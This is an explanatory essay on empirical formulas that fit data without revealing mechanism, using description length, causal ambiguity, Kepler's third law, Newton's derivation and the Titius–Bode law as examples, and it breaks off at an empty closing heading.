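# Compact empirical formulas that fit data without explaining mechanism

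## Summarising data and explaining it

An empirical formula is an equation chosen because it fits measurements rather than derived from an account of what produces them. Kepler's third law gives the time each planet takes to circle the Sun, the Titius–Bode law gives the planets' distances from the Sun, and Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. All three fitted the known numbers well, though at first no one knew why. Physicists later derived Kepler's law from gravity and Balmer's formula from the structure of the atom, but the Titius–Bode law fitted by accident.

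A formula that fits data closely summarises it. An explanation also describes the mechanism, which is the set of parts and interactions that produce the regularity. People have often written down a good summary while knowing nothing about the mechanism. Sometimes there is no mechanism to find because the fit is accidental, meaning that the formula matches the data by chance, or because there was freedom in choosing it, and does not hold in new cases. It is hard to tell beforehand whether a close fit is accidental or reflects a mechanism not yet known.

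### Counting the bits

A formula that fits the data is usually much shorter than the data, and statisticians have a way to measure how much shorter. The description length is the number of bits needed to state the formula, plus the number needed to state the data's departures from it:

L(D) = L(H) + L(D | H)

Here D is the data and H, for hypothesis, is the formula. The departures are the residuals, the differences between the measured values and the values the formula gives. Starting in 1978, Jorma Rissanen developed the minimum description length principle, under which one chooses the formula that makes this sum smallest. Grünwald explains the underlying idea in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data, so finding regularities and compressing are the same activity.

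A table of 100 pairs of numbers, x and y, with 10 bits for each number, takes 1,000 bits per column. If y is exactly three times x in every row, the y column is unnecessary, because the x column and the rule y = 3x reproduce the whole table. If writer and reader have agreed on a set of eight mathematical symbols, each symbol takes 3 bits, and "constant, times, x" takes 9. The value of the constant must also be encoded. One code in Grünwald's tutorial uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for a whole number k, which is a little over 4 bits for the number 3. Even with some extra bits to say which column it replaces, the rule takes a few dozen bits instead of 1,000.

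Real measurements scatter around a formula. If y differs from 3x by a whole number from −3 to +4, there are eight possible residuals, so each takes 3 bits and the y column takes 300 bits plus the rule. That is still a large saving. (When small residuals are more common than large ones, a better code gives the common ones shorter codewords. A residual to which the formula assigns probability P then takes −log₂ P bits.) A more elaborate formula might reduce the 300 bits, but it helps only if it saves more bits than it adds to the rule. A polynomial of degree 99 can pass through all 100 points exactly, leaving no residuals. But to do that for any column of y values, its hundred coefficients must take up at least as many bits as the column itself, so it saves nothing.

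### The same saving from different causes

This arithmetic does not depend on how the table was produced. Suppose x is the reading on a dial and y is the flow of water through a pipe. The dial might control a valve that sets the flow, it might be a meter that the flow drives, or a pump in another room might drive the water and also send a signal to the dial, with neither affecting the other. If all three arrangements produce the same 100 rows, the rule y = 3x saves the same number of bits in each. Writing the rule as x = y/3 and dropping the x column instead also saves the same number.

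Someone who wants more water needs to know which arrangement is real. Turning the dial by hand changes the flow only if the dial is a control. Opening a tap further down the pipe moves the dial if it is a meter, but not if it only repeats a signal from the pump. The table does not contain these facts, and the equation cannot express them. In a 1996 UCLA lecture, *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl used a more everyday example to argue that even the fact that a rooster's crow does not cause the sunrise, which everyone understands, is hard to write as an equation.

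Rissanen held that there are only models and data, with no "true state of nature" behind them for a method to find. Grünwald describes his position as milder, but he too treats the preference for short formulas as a strategy for learning from limited data, and he rejects the idea that simple models are more likely to be true.

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, argue that description length can sometimes hint at which of two variables causes the other. In their example, X is a switch with two positions, and Y is a measurement that scatters in a bell curve whose centre moves when the switch does. Over many trials, the values of Y form two humps. If X causes Y, the description needs only a two-way switch and one bell curve that shifts. If Y causes X, it has to start with a two-humped distribution that nothing accounts for, so they prefer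 the first direction. The inference assumes that descriptions are simpler when they follow the causal order. The argument for that assumption rests on a further principle linking causes to description length, and *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) still lists that principle as a postulate. The method doesn't help with y = 3x, where the descriptions in both directions are equally short.

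### The barometer and the storm

Philosophers and statisticians usually illustrate this with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so you can forecast the storm by watching the needle, but you can't cause one by pushing the needle down. Papineau (1978) noted that this is awkward for accounts on which a cause is just one of a set of conditions that together guarantee the effect. A falling needle on an untampered barometer, together with enough water vapour and other conditions, guarantees the storm without causing it.

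Pearl's notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out, distinguishes seeing a reading from setting it. P(storm | needle low), the probability of a storm when someone sees a low reading, is higher than the ordinary probability of a storm. P(storm | do(needle low)), the probability after someone sets the needle low, equals the ordinary probability.

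An intervention means setting one quantity from outside and observing what changes as a result. It is easy to do badly. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and then sets a barometer's needle to match it, the needle's position will still correlate with storms, even though the experimenter moved it each time. Choosing the position at random removes that problem. The act of setting the quantity must also not affect the outcome in some other way. If patients recover because taking a pill raises their hopes, the trial has changed more than the amount of drug in their blood, and the drug itself may have no effect.

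Systems of equations can hide the same ambiguity. Suppose that

Y = 3X + U and Z = X + 2Y + V,

where U and V stand for all the influences nobody measured. Substituting for Y in the equation for Z gives

Z = 7X + W, with W = 2U + V.

The equation for Y can be paired with either version of the equation for Z. The two resulting systems have the same solutions and the same correlations between X, Y and Z. But when someone raises Y by one unit from outside without changing X, Z rises by two if the original equations describe the causes and stays the same if the rewritten ones do. More measurements of the undisturbed system, however precise, will not show which is right.

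Formulas for planets and atoms are harder to test because nobody can, for example, move Jupiter to see how its period changes. New cases must then largely take the place of experiments, and it matters a great deal how much freedom the formula's author had to fit the old cases.

### Freedom in choosing a formula

Chance alone almost never produces a large saving if the code is fixed before the data are seen. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n coin tosses but far fewer short descriptions, so Grünwald shows that the chance of compressing a random sequence by more than k bits is below 1 in 2ᵏ. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. The coin tosses serve as a null model, a way of generating data without the claimed regularity to see how often it appears to fit anyway. By this standard, chance does not explain a rule that saves over 900 bits.

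The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, anyone can invent a code that represents the observed sequence as "1", compressing it to a single bit. People who choose a formula after looking at the numbers do a milder version of this, often without noticing.

Adjustable constants are the familiar way to fit data without explaining it. John von Neumann is supposed to have said that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. *How to fit any dataset with a single parameter* (telescoper, 2021) repeats the remark from Enrico Fermi. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) gives a smooth formula that reproduces any dataset to any accuracy with a single adjustable constant. The method is to write all the data values in binary and join them into one very long number. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place to the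 left, so repeated doubling brings each value to the front in turn. For 1,000 values at 8 bits each, the constant needs about 2,400 decimal digits, so it doesn't compress the data, and the formula predicts nothing past the end of the dataset.

So counting constants is a poor measure of freedom, and counting bits is a better one. The form of the equation matters too. Grünwald reports an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two rival formulas from psychology, each with two constants, for how bright a light of a given intensity looks. The formulas were y = axᵇ and y = a ln(x + b). The experimenters generated noisy samples of four points from the logarithmic formula and fitted both formulas to them. The power formula, though wrong, fitted better in 67% of the trials because it can take more shapes.

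Allowing exceptions gives an author another source of freedom. Suppose y = 3x fails in ten of the 100 rows. Identifying one row takes nearly 7 bits and stating its value takes 10, so ten exceptions add about 170 bits, and the rule is still well worth having. But if the author finds a reason to set the ten rows aside and doesn't count those bits, the total is too low. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that such choices about what to collect, analyse and report, when undisclosed, push the false-positive rate in psychology experiments far above the nominal 5%.

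Readers also seldom learn how many formulas someone tried before finding one that worked. A case from 1971 is unusually clear because other people repeated the search publicly. The fine-structure constant measures the strength of electromagnetism, and its inverse is close to 137. Physics Today's *A mathematician's version of the fine-structure constant* reported that Armand Wyler had obtained 137.03608 from an expression containing only whole numbers, roots and π. The measured value was 137.03602 ± 0.00021. One theorist told the magazine that Wyler might well be right, since playing with numbers was very unlikely to produce such good agreement.

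In *A new pastime*, a letter to the same magazine, Roskies described a computer search through products of powers of 2, 3, 5 and π. The exponents ran from −5 to +5 in whole numbers, halves, thirds and quarters, which allows 61 values for each exponent and nearly 14 million products. In under 30 seconds the program found five more that fit as well as Wyler's. In the same column, Asher Peres worked out how many hits to expect from arithmetic alone, which amounts to a null model. His figures imply about 0.3 chance hits among expressions with exponents no larger overall than Wyler's, or roughly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one.

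Comparing description lengths leads to the same conclusion. Wyler's expression for the inverse constant is the fourth root of 2¹⁹ × 3⁻⁷ × 5 × π¹¹. In the whole-number code used above, those exponents take about 25 bits. Picking out the measured value from all the numbers between 0 and 256, to the accuracy available in 1971, takes about 19 bits, so the formula was longer than the value it was meant to summarise. There are some 33 million strings of 25 bits, and among that many candidates a match good to one part in 600,000 is unsurprising.

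Wyler replied that his number was different because he had derived it from a symmetry group connected with Maxwell's equations. That is a fair kind of reply, since a real derivation leaves its author much less room to choose, but many theorists said they had trouble understanding this one. The physicist Adler, whom MathWorld quotes, called the constant "a number in search of a theory" in 1972 and left the question open. Better measurements have since ruled out Wyler's value. *Calculating the fine structure constant, part 2*, from motionmountain, lists a recent result of 137.035999206, with an uncertainty of 11 in the last two digits. Wyler's value misses that by about 7,500 times the uncertainty. One of Roskies's throwaway products, 137.036007, is ten times closer but still misses by about 700 times the uncertainty.

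### Formulas found by computer

Roskies's program was a crude ancestor of symbolic regression, now a standard tool, in which a computer searches for a short equation that fits given data. Ordinary regression adjusts only the constants in an equation whose form a person has chosen, while symbolic regression also varies the operations and their order.

With so many candidates, a formula's length has to count against it, and the survey *Are you sure?* (2026) includes minimum description length among the ways to do this. In Desmond's version, from *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), a formula of k symbols chosen from n different ones adds k log n to the description length, and each constant adds more the more precisely it has to be stated.

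Desmond tried this on the expansion of the universe, for which theory already supplies a formula. The Friedmann equation, which cosmologists derive from general relativity, gives the expansion rate H at redshift z, a measure of how far back in time one is looking. In its simplest form, H² is proportional to Ω_Λ + Ω_m(1 + z)³, where the two Ω terms are the shares of dark energy and matter. The search's top formula for 32 measurements of the expansion rate from ageing galaxies was H² proportional to (1 + z)², which has no theory behind it. It beat the Friedmann equation by about 10 bits, or odds of 1,240 to 1, and 37 other formulas also ranked above Friedmann's. A different formula, also shorter than Friedmann's, ranked first on data from 1,590 supernovae.

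Over the narrow range of redshifts in the data, the winning formulas give nearly the same curve as the Friedmann equation, and with limited data the shorter formula wins, so Desmond does not conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. The curves diverge at higher redshifts. At redshift 9, the formula from the galaxy data gives an H² 100 times its present value, compared with about 300 times for the Friedmann equation with matter at 30% of the total.

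## Kepler's nested solids and his third law, 1596 to 1687

Johannes Kepler (1571–1630) published two rules for the sizes of the planets' orbits. In 1596 he spaced the orbits of the six known planets by nesting the five regular solids of Greek geometry between them, and in 1619 he related each planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. He fitted both rules to the same six planets and never gave up either. The solids fit by accident. The 1619 rule, which astronomers now call his third law, follows from gravity, as Isaac Newton showed more than fifty years after Kepler's death.

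### Five solids for six planets

Copernicus had argued in 1543 that the Earth is one of six planets circling the Sun, and his system fixed their relative distances from the Sun. Kepler, then a young schoolteacher in Graz, wanted to know why there were six and why they were spaced as they were. The *Johannes Kepler* entry in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography (2008) quotes his account of finding an answer. On 19 July 1595, after most of a summer of failed attempts, he was drawing triangles inside a circle for his class. He noticed that their crossing sides outlined a smaller circle, and that the two circles had almost the same proportion as the orbits of Saturn and Jupiter. Other flat figures did not fit the other planets, so he tried solids. There are infinitely many regular polygons but exactly five regular solids, which matched the number of gaps between the six planets.

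A regular solid has one sphere that passes through its corners and a smaller one that touches the middle of each face. The smaller radius is 0.333 times the larger for a tetrahedron, 0.577 for a cube or an octahedron, and 0.795 for a dodecahedron or an icosahedron. Kepler put one solid between each pair of neighboring planets, with the outer planet's sphere around it and the inner planet's sphere inside it. Because a planet's distance from the Sun varies, each sphere had to be a shell with some thickness. The solid's ratio should therefore match the inner planet's greatest distance divided by the outer planet's least distance.

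| Gap | Solid | Ratio from the solid | Ratio from Copernicus | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn to Jupiter | Cube | 0.577 | 0.635 | −9% |
| Jupiter to Mars | Tetrahedron | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0% |
| Mars to Earth | Dodecahedron | 0.795 | 0.757 | +5% |
| Earth to Venus | Icosahedron | 0.795 | 0.794 | +0.1% |
| Venus to Mercury | Octahedron | 0.577, changed to 0.707 | 0.723 | −20%, changed to −2% |

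The octahedron missed Mercury by 20 percent, so Kepler instead used a wider sphere that fits the square formed by four of the octahedron's edges. He let the 9 percent error for Jupiter stand, reasoning that "no one will wonder, considering such a great distance."

Kepler's scheme seems to fit the planetary distances well, but it saved little or nothing as a summary of them. The five ratios, which lie between a third and four-fifths, take about 3 bits each to state to within 5 percent, or 16 bits in all. The solids can go in 30 orders that give different ratios, so specifying one takes 5 bits. Specifying which planet gets the special sphere takes 2 more, before describing the sphere. That leaves at most 9 bits to describe the idea of nested solids, and the ratio for Jupiter is still wrong. The scheme appealed mainly because it gave a reason for there being six planets.

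Kepler also suggested that the errors might come from Copernicus's distances. This was reasonable, and it could be tested with better measurements, which the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had. Kepler joined him in 1600. Kepler's *Harmonies of the World* (1619 in Latin, 1939 in English) reports that the tetrahedron still fitted, but the octahedron cut deep into Mercury's shell, and the dodecahedron and icosahedron did not reach the shells they were supposed to touch. In 1596 the icosahedron had been right to about one part in 800. Now it left a gap before Venus that Kepler could not close even by thickening the Earth's shell to include the Moon's orbit.

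Kepler responded by adding to the scheme. A star-shaped relative of the dodecahedron, which he called the echinus, or hedgehog, happened to fit between Mars and Venus if one skipped the Earth. He also decided that God had adjusted the orbits so that the planets' fastest and slowest motions, as seen from the Sun, would stand in the ratios of musical intervals. Each of the five pairs of neighbouring planets can be compared in four ways, fastest with slowest and so on, giving 20 comparisons. Kepler found that nearly all of the principal comparisons came close enough to some interval that the ear would hardly notice the difference. This is weak evidence for his idea, because there are many intervals to choose from and he allowed small misses.

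Kepler's scheme explained why there were exactly six planets, so William Herschel's discovery of a seventh, Uranus, in 1781 refuted it. A formula with an adjustable constant can sometimes accommodate a new planet, but seven planets have six gaps between them, and there are only five regular solids.

### A rule for the periods

The book of 1596 also contained a first attempt to relate distances to periods, the times the planets take to circle the Sun. Kepler reasoned that an outer planet is slower to complete its orbit for two reasons: it has further to go, and the Sun, which he thought drove the planets round, pushes it less strongly. He took this to mean that the proportional increase in the period is twice the proportional increase in the distance:

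(T₁ − T₀)/T₀ = 2(r₁ − r₀)/r₀

Here T₀ and r₀ are the period and distance of the inner planet, and T₁ and r₁ those of the outer one. Madden, in *The Origins of Kepler's Third Law*, points out that this rule is inconsistent. Starting from Mercury's period of 88 days, it gives 240.8 days for Venus and then 425.3 for the Earth, but going directly from Mercury to the Earth gives 366.8. Kepler applied the rule only to neighbouring planets, where it missed Copernicus's distances by up to 13 percent. When he reissued the book in 1621, he added a note, "Here the mistake begins", explaining that his argument should have made the period proportional to the square of the distance. He also observed that the mistaken rule fitted the data better than the square rule.

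He thought of the right rule on 8 March 1618, got the calculation wrong, rejected it, and came back to it on 15 May. In the version of the passage that INTERS's *Astronomy and Speculation into the Celestial Harmonies* reprints from a 1997 translation, he calls it "absolutely certain and exact". The period is proportional to the 3/2 power of the mean distance, or in the usual form

T² ∝ a³

where T is the period and a is the mean distance. (Kepler had already shown that Mars moves in an ellipse, and a is half the ellipse's long axis.) He gave Saturn as an example. It takes about 30 years to go round. The cube root of 30 is a little over 3, the square of that is a little over 9, and Saturn is a little over nine times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

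The rule would have looked much less convincing in 1596. With Copernicus's distances, it misses the ratio of Mercury's orbit to Venus's by 7 percent and the ratio of Jupiter's to Saturn's by 5 percent, which is not obviously better than the solids. Brahe's observations made the fit much closer. The table gives the distances Kepler had by 1618 and his periods beside modern values. Distances are in units of the Earth's distance and periods are in days. The last two columns give a³/T² relative to the Earth's value, so every entry should be 1 if the law holds.

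| Planet | a, Kepler | a, modern | T, Kepler | T, modern | a³/T², Kepler | a³/T², modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.389 | 0.38710 | 87.97 | 87.969 | 1.015 | 1.0000 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.72333 | 224.70 | 224.701 | 1.003 | 1.0000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.00000 | 365.25 | 365.256 | 1.000 | 1.0000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.52369 | 686.98 | 686.980 | 1.001 | 1.0000 |
| Jupiter | 5.200 | 5.20283 | 4332.62 | 4332.589 | 0.999 | 1.0010 |
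| Saturn | 9.510 | 9.53876 | 10759.20 | 10759.22 | 0.991 | 1.0003 |

The largest departures in Kepler's column, for Mercury and Saturn, are half a percent or less in distance. Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014), a set of lecture notes, attributes Mercury's to a poor correction for the bending of light in the atmosphere, and Saturn's to Brahe's limited data on a planet that takes so long to go round. The smaller discrepancy for Venus was harder to explain. Kepler did not discuss any of this. He announced the law without presenting evidence, although a reader could check it from numbers elsewhere in the book.

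The third law saves many more bits than the solids. Stating five planets' distances relative to the Earth's, to within half a percent, takes about 8 bits each, or 40 in all. Someone who already has the periods can calculate those distances using the exponent 3/2, whose two whole numbers take about 7 bits in the code described earlier. Kepler had been looking for a rule for 22 years, so the count should allow for failed attempts, but even a thousand of them would reduce the saving by only 10 bits.

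So chance was already a poor explanation in 1619, but it was less clear that the exponent was exactly 3/2. With only six planets and small remaining errors, a slightly different relationship might have fit as well. The Tufts University notes add that coincidence was a real worry with so few cases, as the Titius–Bode law later showed, but that the close fit counted against it.

Better measurements also supported Kepler's third law. Astronomers could measure periods more precisely than distances, so they could assume the law was exact and use it to correct the distances. Those corrections would have moved Mercury inwards and Saturn outwards. Radar and spacecraft measurements, which don't rely on the law, have since shown that both corrections were in the right direction. By contrast, more accurate data had made the solids fit worse, even in the gap where they had fitted almost perfectly.

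### The moons of Jupiter

Galileo found four moons circling Jupiter in 1610. Kepler tested his third law on them in the *Epitome of Copernican Astronomy*, a textbook he published in parts between 1617 and 1621. With figures from the astronomer Simon Marius, the law held to within about 30 percent. Modern figures fit it far better. Callisto, the outermost of the four, is 4.465 times as far from Jupiter as Io, the innermost, and takes 9.43 times as long to go round, matching the 3/2 power of 4.465.

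The exponent for Jupiter's moons is the same as for the planets, but the constant is different. In the table's units, a³/T² is 1 for the planets and about 1/1047 for the moons.

This is strong evidence because Kepler had already chosen the exponent, 3/2, to fit the planets and could not change it to fit the moons. He could adjust only the constant, which one moon is enough to determine, so the other three moons tested the law. An error of 30 percent makes these tests loose, but they still rule out some other exponents. If periods were proportional to distance, Callisto would take 4.5 times as long as Io to complete an orbit, and if they were proportional to the square of distance, it would take 20 times as long. Both are well outside 30 percent of the true figure, although an exponent of 5/3 would have passed.

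Jupiter's four moons follow a curve of the same shape as the six planets do, which there would be no reason to expect if the planets' fit were a coincidence. The agreement suggests that something common to the Sun and Jupiter produces the exponent, and the different constants suggest that the two bodies have different amounts of it. This is a useful hint about where to look for a mechanism, and it could not have come from the planets alone.

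Philosophers make a related distinction between generalisations that happen to be true and those that also apply to new cases. All the coins in someone's pocket may be silver, but that doesn't mean a penny would be silver if it were put there. In 1619 the third law could be used to calculate how long a seventh planet would take to orbit the Sun at a given distance, whereas the theory of the solids implied that there could be no seventh planet. When Uranus was discovered, 19.19 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, the law held for it to within 0.2 percent.

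### Kepler's magnetic Sun

Kepler did not think of his law as a bare description. He gave the fourth book of the *Epitome* the subtitle "Celestial Physics", and in it he tried to explain why the exponent is 3/2. He believed that the Sun rotates and gives off something like magnetism, which sweeps the planets round with it. A planet's period, in his account, depends on four things:

T ∝ (L × M)/(S × V)

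L is the length of the path, and a longer path takes more time to travel. M is the amount of matter in the planet, which resists being moved. S is the strength of the Sun's magnetic push at the planet's distance. V is the planet's volume, and a bigger planet absorbs more of the push.

The path length L is proportional to the distance a. Kepler held that the push S weakens in proportion to distance, so S is proportional to 1/a. L/S is therefore proportional to a², which would give an exponent of 2. The exponent becomes 3/2 only if the remaining factor, the planet's density M/V, is proportional to 1/√a, so Kepler supposed that the planets' densities decrease with distance from the Sun in that proportion.

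Kepler had almost no independent evidence for the planets' densities. Telescopes gave him rough sizes for some of the planets, but he had no measurements of their masses, and the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography describes him as falling back on vague principles of cosmic design. In effect, he could choose each planet's density freely, and he chose values that reproduced the periods he already knew. The Tufts University notes criticize his physics as a whole on the same grounds, that it yielded very little beyond what he had assumed.

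It was also wrong, because a moving planet needs no push to keep it going, and the force on it points towards the Sun, not along its path. A planet's density has no effect on its period. The densities do not follow his rule either. It would make Mercury 1.6 times as dense as the Earth and Saturn a third as dense, but Mercury is slightly less dense than the Earth and Saturn about an eighth as dense. In *Harmonies of the World*, a year or so before this part of the *Epitome*, he had thought it very probable that the planets' bulks were in proportion to their periods, which would make Saturn 30 times as large as the Earth and Jupiter only 12 times, although Jupiter is larger than Saturn.

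Kepler wanted a physical cause partly to avoid being misled by numbers that agreed by coincidence. This was sensible but unusual for the time, and in 1616 his former teacher Michael Maestlin advised him to leave physical causes out of astronomy. But a mechanism protects against coincidence only if it has some support besides the formula it was built to explain, and Kepler's had very little.

### Newton's derivation

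Newton published his theory of gravity in the *Principia* in 1687. The third law follows from that theory in a few lines of algebra for a circular orbit.

A planet moving at a steady speed v round a circle of radius a accelerates towards the centre at a rate v²/a. It travels the circumference, 2πa, in one period T, so v = 2πa/T. Substituting this for v gives

acceleration = 4π²a/T²

Gravity supplies the force that bends the planet's path. The Sun, of mass M, pulls a planet of mass m with a force GMm/a², where G is a constant that is the same for all bodies. The a² in the denominator makes this an inverse-square force: at twice the distance, the pull is a quarter as strong. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration, GM/a², in which m no longer appears. The two expressions describe the same acceleration, so

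4π²a/T² = GM/a²

and rearranging gives

T² = 4π²a³/(GM)

This is Kepler's third law with its constant written explicitly. The proof for ellipses is longer but gives the same formula, where a is half the long axis.

The exponent comes from the way gravity weakens with distance. If the force fell off as 1/a, T² would be proportional to a², and if it fell off as 1/a³, to a⁴. Conversely, Kepler's exponent, taken from observations, shows that the force is inverse-square. The same force also has to account for other facts, such as the elliptical shape of the orbits and the fall of objects on Earth, and these give it the independent support that Kepler's magnetism lacked.

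The derivation so far treats the Sun as fixed, but the planet pulls on the Sun as well, and both circle their common centre of mass. If a is the distance between them, the planet's own circle has the slightly smaller radius aM/(M + m). Its acceleration is therefore 4π²aM/((M + m)T²), while the Sun's pull on it is still GM/a² per unit of mass. Setting these equal gives Newton's corrected form:

T² = 4π²a³/(G(M + m))

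Strictly speaking, then, the law that Kepler called exact is not exact. A heavier planet goes round slightly faster than a lighter one at the same distance. Jupiter's mass is about 1/1047 of the Sun's, so its period is shorter by a factor of

1/√(1 + 1/1047) ≈ 1 − 1/2094

or about 0.05 percent. That is two days out of nearly twelve years. Kepler had no chance of noticing it. The same effect amounts to 0.03 percent in distance, and his distance for Jupiter was off by about 0.05 percent.

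The correction is visible in the modern column of the table, where Jupiter's value is 1.0010 and not 1. Saturn, with about 1/3500 of the Sun's mass, has 1.0003. (Astronomers usually calculate the mean distances in such tables from the periods with the help of Newton's formula, so these two figures illustrate the correction more than they test it.)

The formula also explains why Jupiter's moons have a different constant from the planets. For bodies much lighter than the one they circle, a³/T² is GM/4π², which depends only on the central mass. The moons' constant is 1/1047 of the planets' because Jupiter has 1/1047 of the Sun's mass. Newton used moons in this way to compare the masses of Jupiter, Saturn and the Earth with that of the Sun. Kepler could have calculated the same number from good enough data, but he would have had no reason to think it was a ratio of masses. The mass calculated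 from the moons also predicts the two-day shortening of Jupiter's period.

Other small departures come from the planets' pulls on one another. By 1625 Kepler was confident that Jupiter and Saturn were slowly drifting from his tables, and he suspected that the two planets were affecting each other, but he could not calculate by how much. Newton's theory gave the force between any two planets, so astronomers could calculate the expected drift and compare it with observations.

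Newton's formula also applies to cases that nobody has observed. If the Sun were twice as heavy, a planet in a circular orbit at the Earth's distance would orbit in 1/√2 of a year, or 258 days. Kepler's formula can't give this result because it doesn't include the Sun's mass. His magnetic theory did predict that Jupiter would take twice as long to orbit if it were twice as dense but the same size, whereas Newton's formula predicts that the period would shorten by another 0.05 percent.

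Planets can't be moved to test Newton's formula, but since 1957 engineers have been putting satellites into orbits they choose. For a satellite to stay above one point on the equator, its period must match the Earth's rotation. Newton's formula puts that orbit about 42,164 km from the Earth's centre, and satellites placed there do keep pace with the ground below.

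## The Titius–Bode law and its tests, 1766 to 2025

In 1766 Johann Daniel Titius published a German translation of a book about nature by Charles Bonnet and added two paragraphs of his own. If Saturn's distance from the Sun is 100 parts, Titius wrote, then Mercury's is 4, Venus's is 4 + 3, the Earth's is 4 + 6, Mars's is 4 + 12, Jupiter's is 4 + 48 and Saturn's is 4 + 96. The number added to 4 doubles at each step, although astronomers knew of nothing at 4 + 24. Johann Elert Bode, then 25, repeated the pattern in a footnote to an astronomy book in 1772, and it became known as Bode's law. In units of the Earth's distance, the rule is

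a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where a is a planet's mean distance from the Sun and n counts outwards from Venus, which is 0. Kepler's third law gives a planet's distance only to someone who knows its period. This rule needs only the planet's place in the order.

| Body | Discovered | n | Distance from the rule | Actual distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.387 | +3% |
| Venus | | 0 | 0.7 | 0.723 | −3% |
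| Earth | | 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0% |
| Mars | | 2 | 1.6 | 1.524 | +5% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | | 4 | 5.2 | 5.203 | 0% |
| Saturn | | 5 | 10.0 | 9.539 | +5% |
| Uranus | 1781 | 6 | 19.6 | 19.19 | +2% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 7 | 38.8 | 30.07 | +29% |
| Pluto | 1930 | 8 | 77.2 | 39.5 | +95% |

For Mercury, the next whole number inwards from Venus is −1, which gives 0.55, or 42 percent too far out. The law instead sets n to minus infinity, which makes 2ⁿ zero and leaves 0.4, so the constant is in practice just Mercury's distance. Hayes and Tremaine (1998), in *Fitting Selected Random Planetary Systems to Titius–Bode Laws*, point out that the only reason for doing this is that it fits better. This choice also implies an endless series of empty places between Venus and Mercury, at 0.55, 0.475, 0.4375 and so on.

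The rule was also never exact. Its distances for Mars and Saturn were off by 5 percent, far more than Kepler's were.

### Two successes and a failure

Uranus, discovered in 1781, was 19.2 astronomical units from the Sun, where the rule gives 19.6. Bode then urged astronomers to look for the missing planet at 2.8, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres at 2.77. The rule's percentage error is smaller for these two bodies than for Mercury, Venus, Mars or Saturn, which it was made to fit.

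Ceres turned out to be one of many asteroids. Another large one, Vesta, orbits at 2.36 AU, which the rule misses by 19 percent. Hayes and Tremaine also question whether the asteroid belt should count as a planet, since its total mass is far smaller than any planet's.

The next test came from Uranus, which was drifting from its calculated path. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each tried to locate an unseen planet that could cause the drift. Both needed to assume a starting distance, and chose one near the rule's figure for the next planet, 38.8 AU. Bovaird and Lineweaver (2013), in *Exoplanet Predictions Based on the Generalised Titius-Bode Relation*, credit the rule with an important part in the discovery. Observers found Neptune in 1846, close to the direction Le Verrier had given, but its distance was 30.1 AU. Calculations from Newton's theory could still give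 roughly the right direction because a heavier planet further out pulls on Uranus much as a lighter, nearer one does.

The rule's 29 percent error for Neptune is nearly six times its largest error for any previously known planet. Pluto, discovered in 1930, has an average distance from the Sun only 2 percent off the one the rule predicted for Neptune, so someone who left out Neptune could claim that the rule had worked again.

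### Why two correct predictions were not enough

Neither success depended on the details of the formula. Jupiter is 3.4 times as far from the Sun as Mars, while no other neighbouring planets known in 1766 differed by a factor of more than 1.9. Anyone who expected roughly equal ratios between neighbours would have put a planet between Mars and Jupiter, and the geometric mean of their distances is √(1.524 × 5.203), or 2.82 AU. Doubling Saturn's distance gives 19.1 AU for Uranus, which is slightly closer to the true distance than the rule's figure.

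The predictions could also plausibly have succeeded by luck. The rule's outer distances are about a factor of two apart, so any planet in that region is fairly near one of them. If a planet beyond Saturn is equally likely to be anywhere on a logarithmic scale, it has a 14 percent chance of being within 5 percent of a predicted distance. A body between Mars and Jupiter has an 8 percent chance of being within 5 percent of 2.8 astronomical units. The chance of both is about 1 in 85, which is suggestive, but Neptune later had the same 14 percent chance of a match and missed.

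Counting bits gives a similar result. In 1766, listing five planets' distances relative to the Earth's, to within 5 percent, took about 5 bits per planet, or 25 in all. In the code described earlier, the rule's whole numbers (4, 3 and 2) take 12 bits, its other symbols (plus, times, power and n) take another 12, and the empty place and Mercury's special n add about 3 each. That makes 30 bits, so at first the rule saved nothing. By 1801, Uranus and Ceres had been added and the rule no longer had an empty place, so the list took 35 bits and the rule took 27. Marking Neptune as an exception takes about 3 bits more than listing it normally, which reduces the saving from 8 bits to 5. Chance can produce a saving that large up to once in 32 attempts, and people had been looking for a rule of planetary distances since Kepler.

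Some astronomers tried to improve the formula instead of giving it up. In 1913 Mary Blagg replaced the ratio of 2 with 1.7275 and added a correction curve drawn through the positions of the known planets and moons. Her formula was therefore guaranteed to fit those bodies closely, and only later discoveries could test it. In 1953 A. E. Roy reported that six bodies discovered since 1913 all fitted. But four of them shared places in the sequence with moons that Blagg had already used, and the formula is off by about 6 percent for the other two, Pluto and Uranus's moon Miranda.

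Blagg had found nearly the same ratio among the moons of Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus as among the planets. That would be important if it held, because Kepler's third law has the same exponent for moons as for planets. Krommydas and Scardigli (2025), in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius–Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, describe the ratios as roughly the same, but their figures are 1.71 for the planets, 1.73 for Jupiter's moons, 1.60 for Saturn's and 1.47 for Uranus's. Over eight steps, a ratio of 1.71 multiplies the distance by about 73, and 1.47 by only about 22.

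### Good and Efron's disagreement

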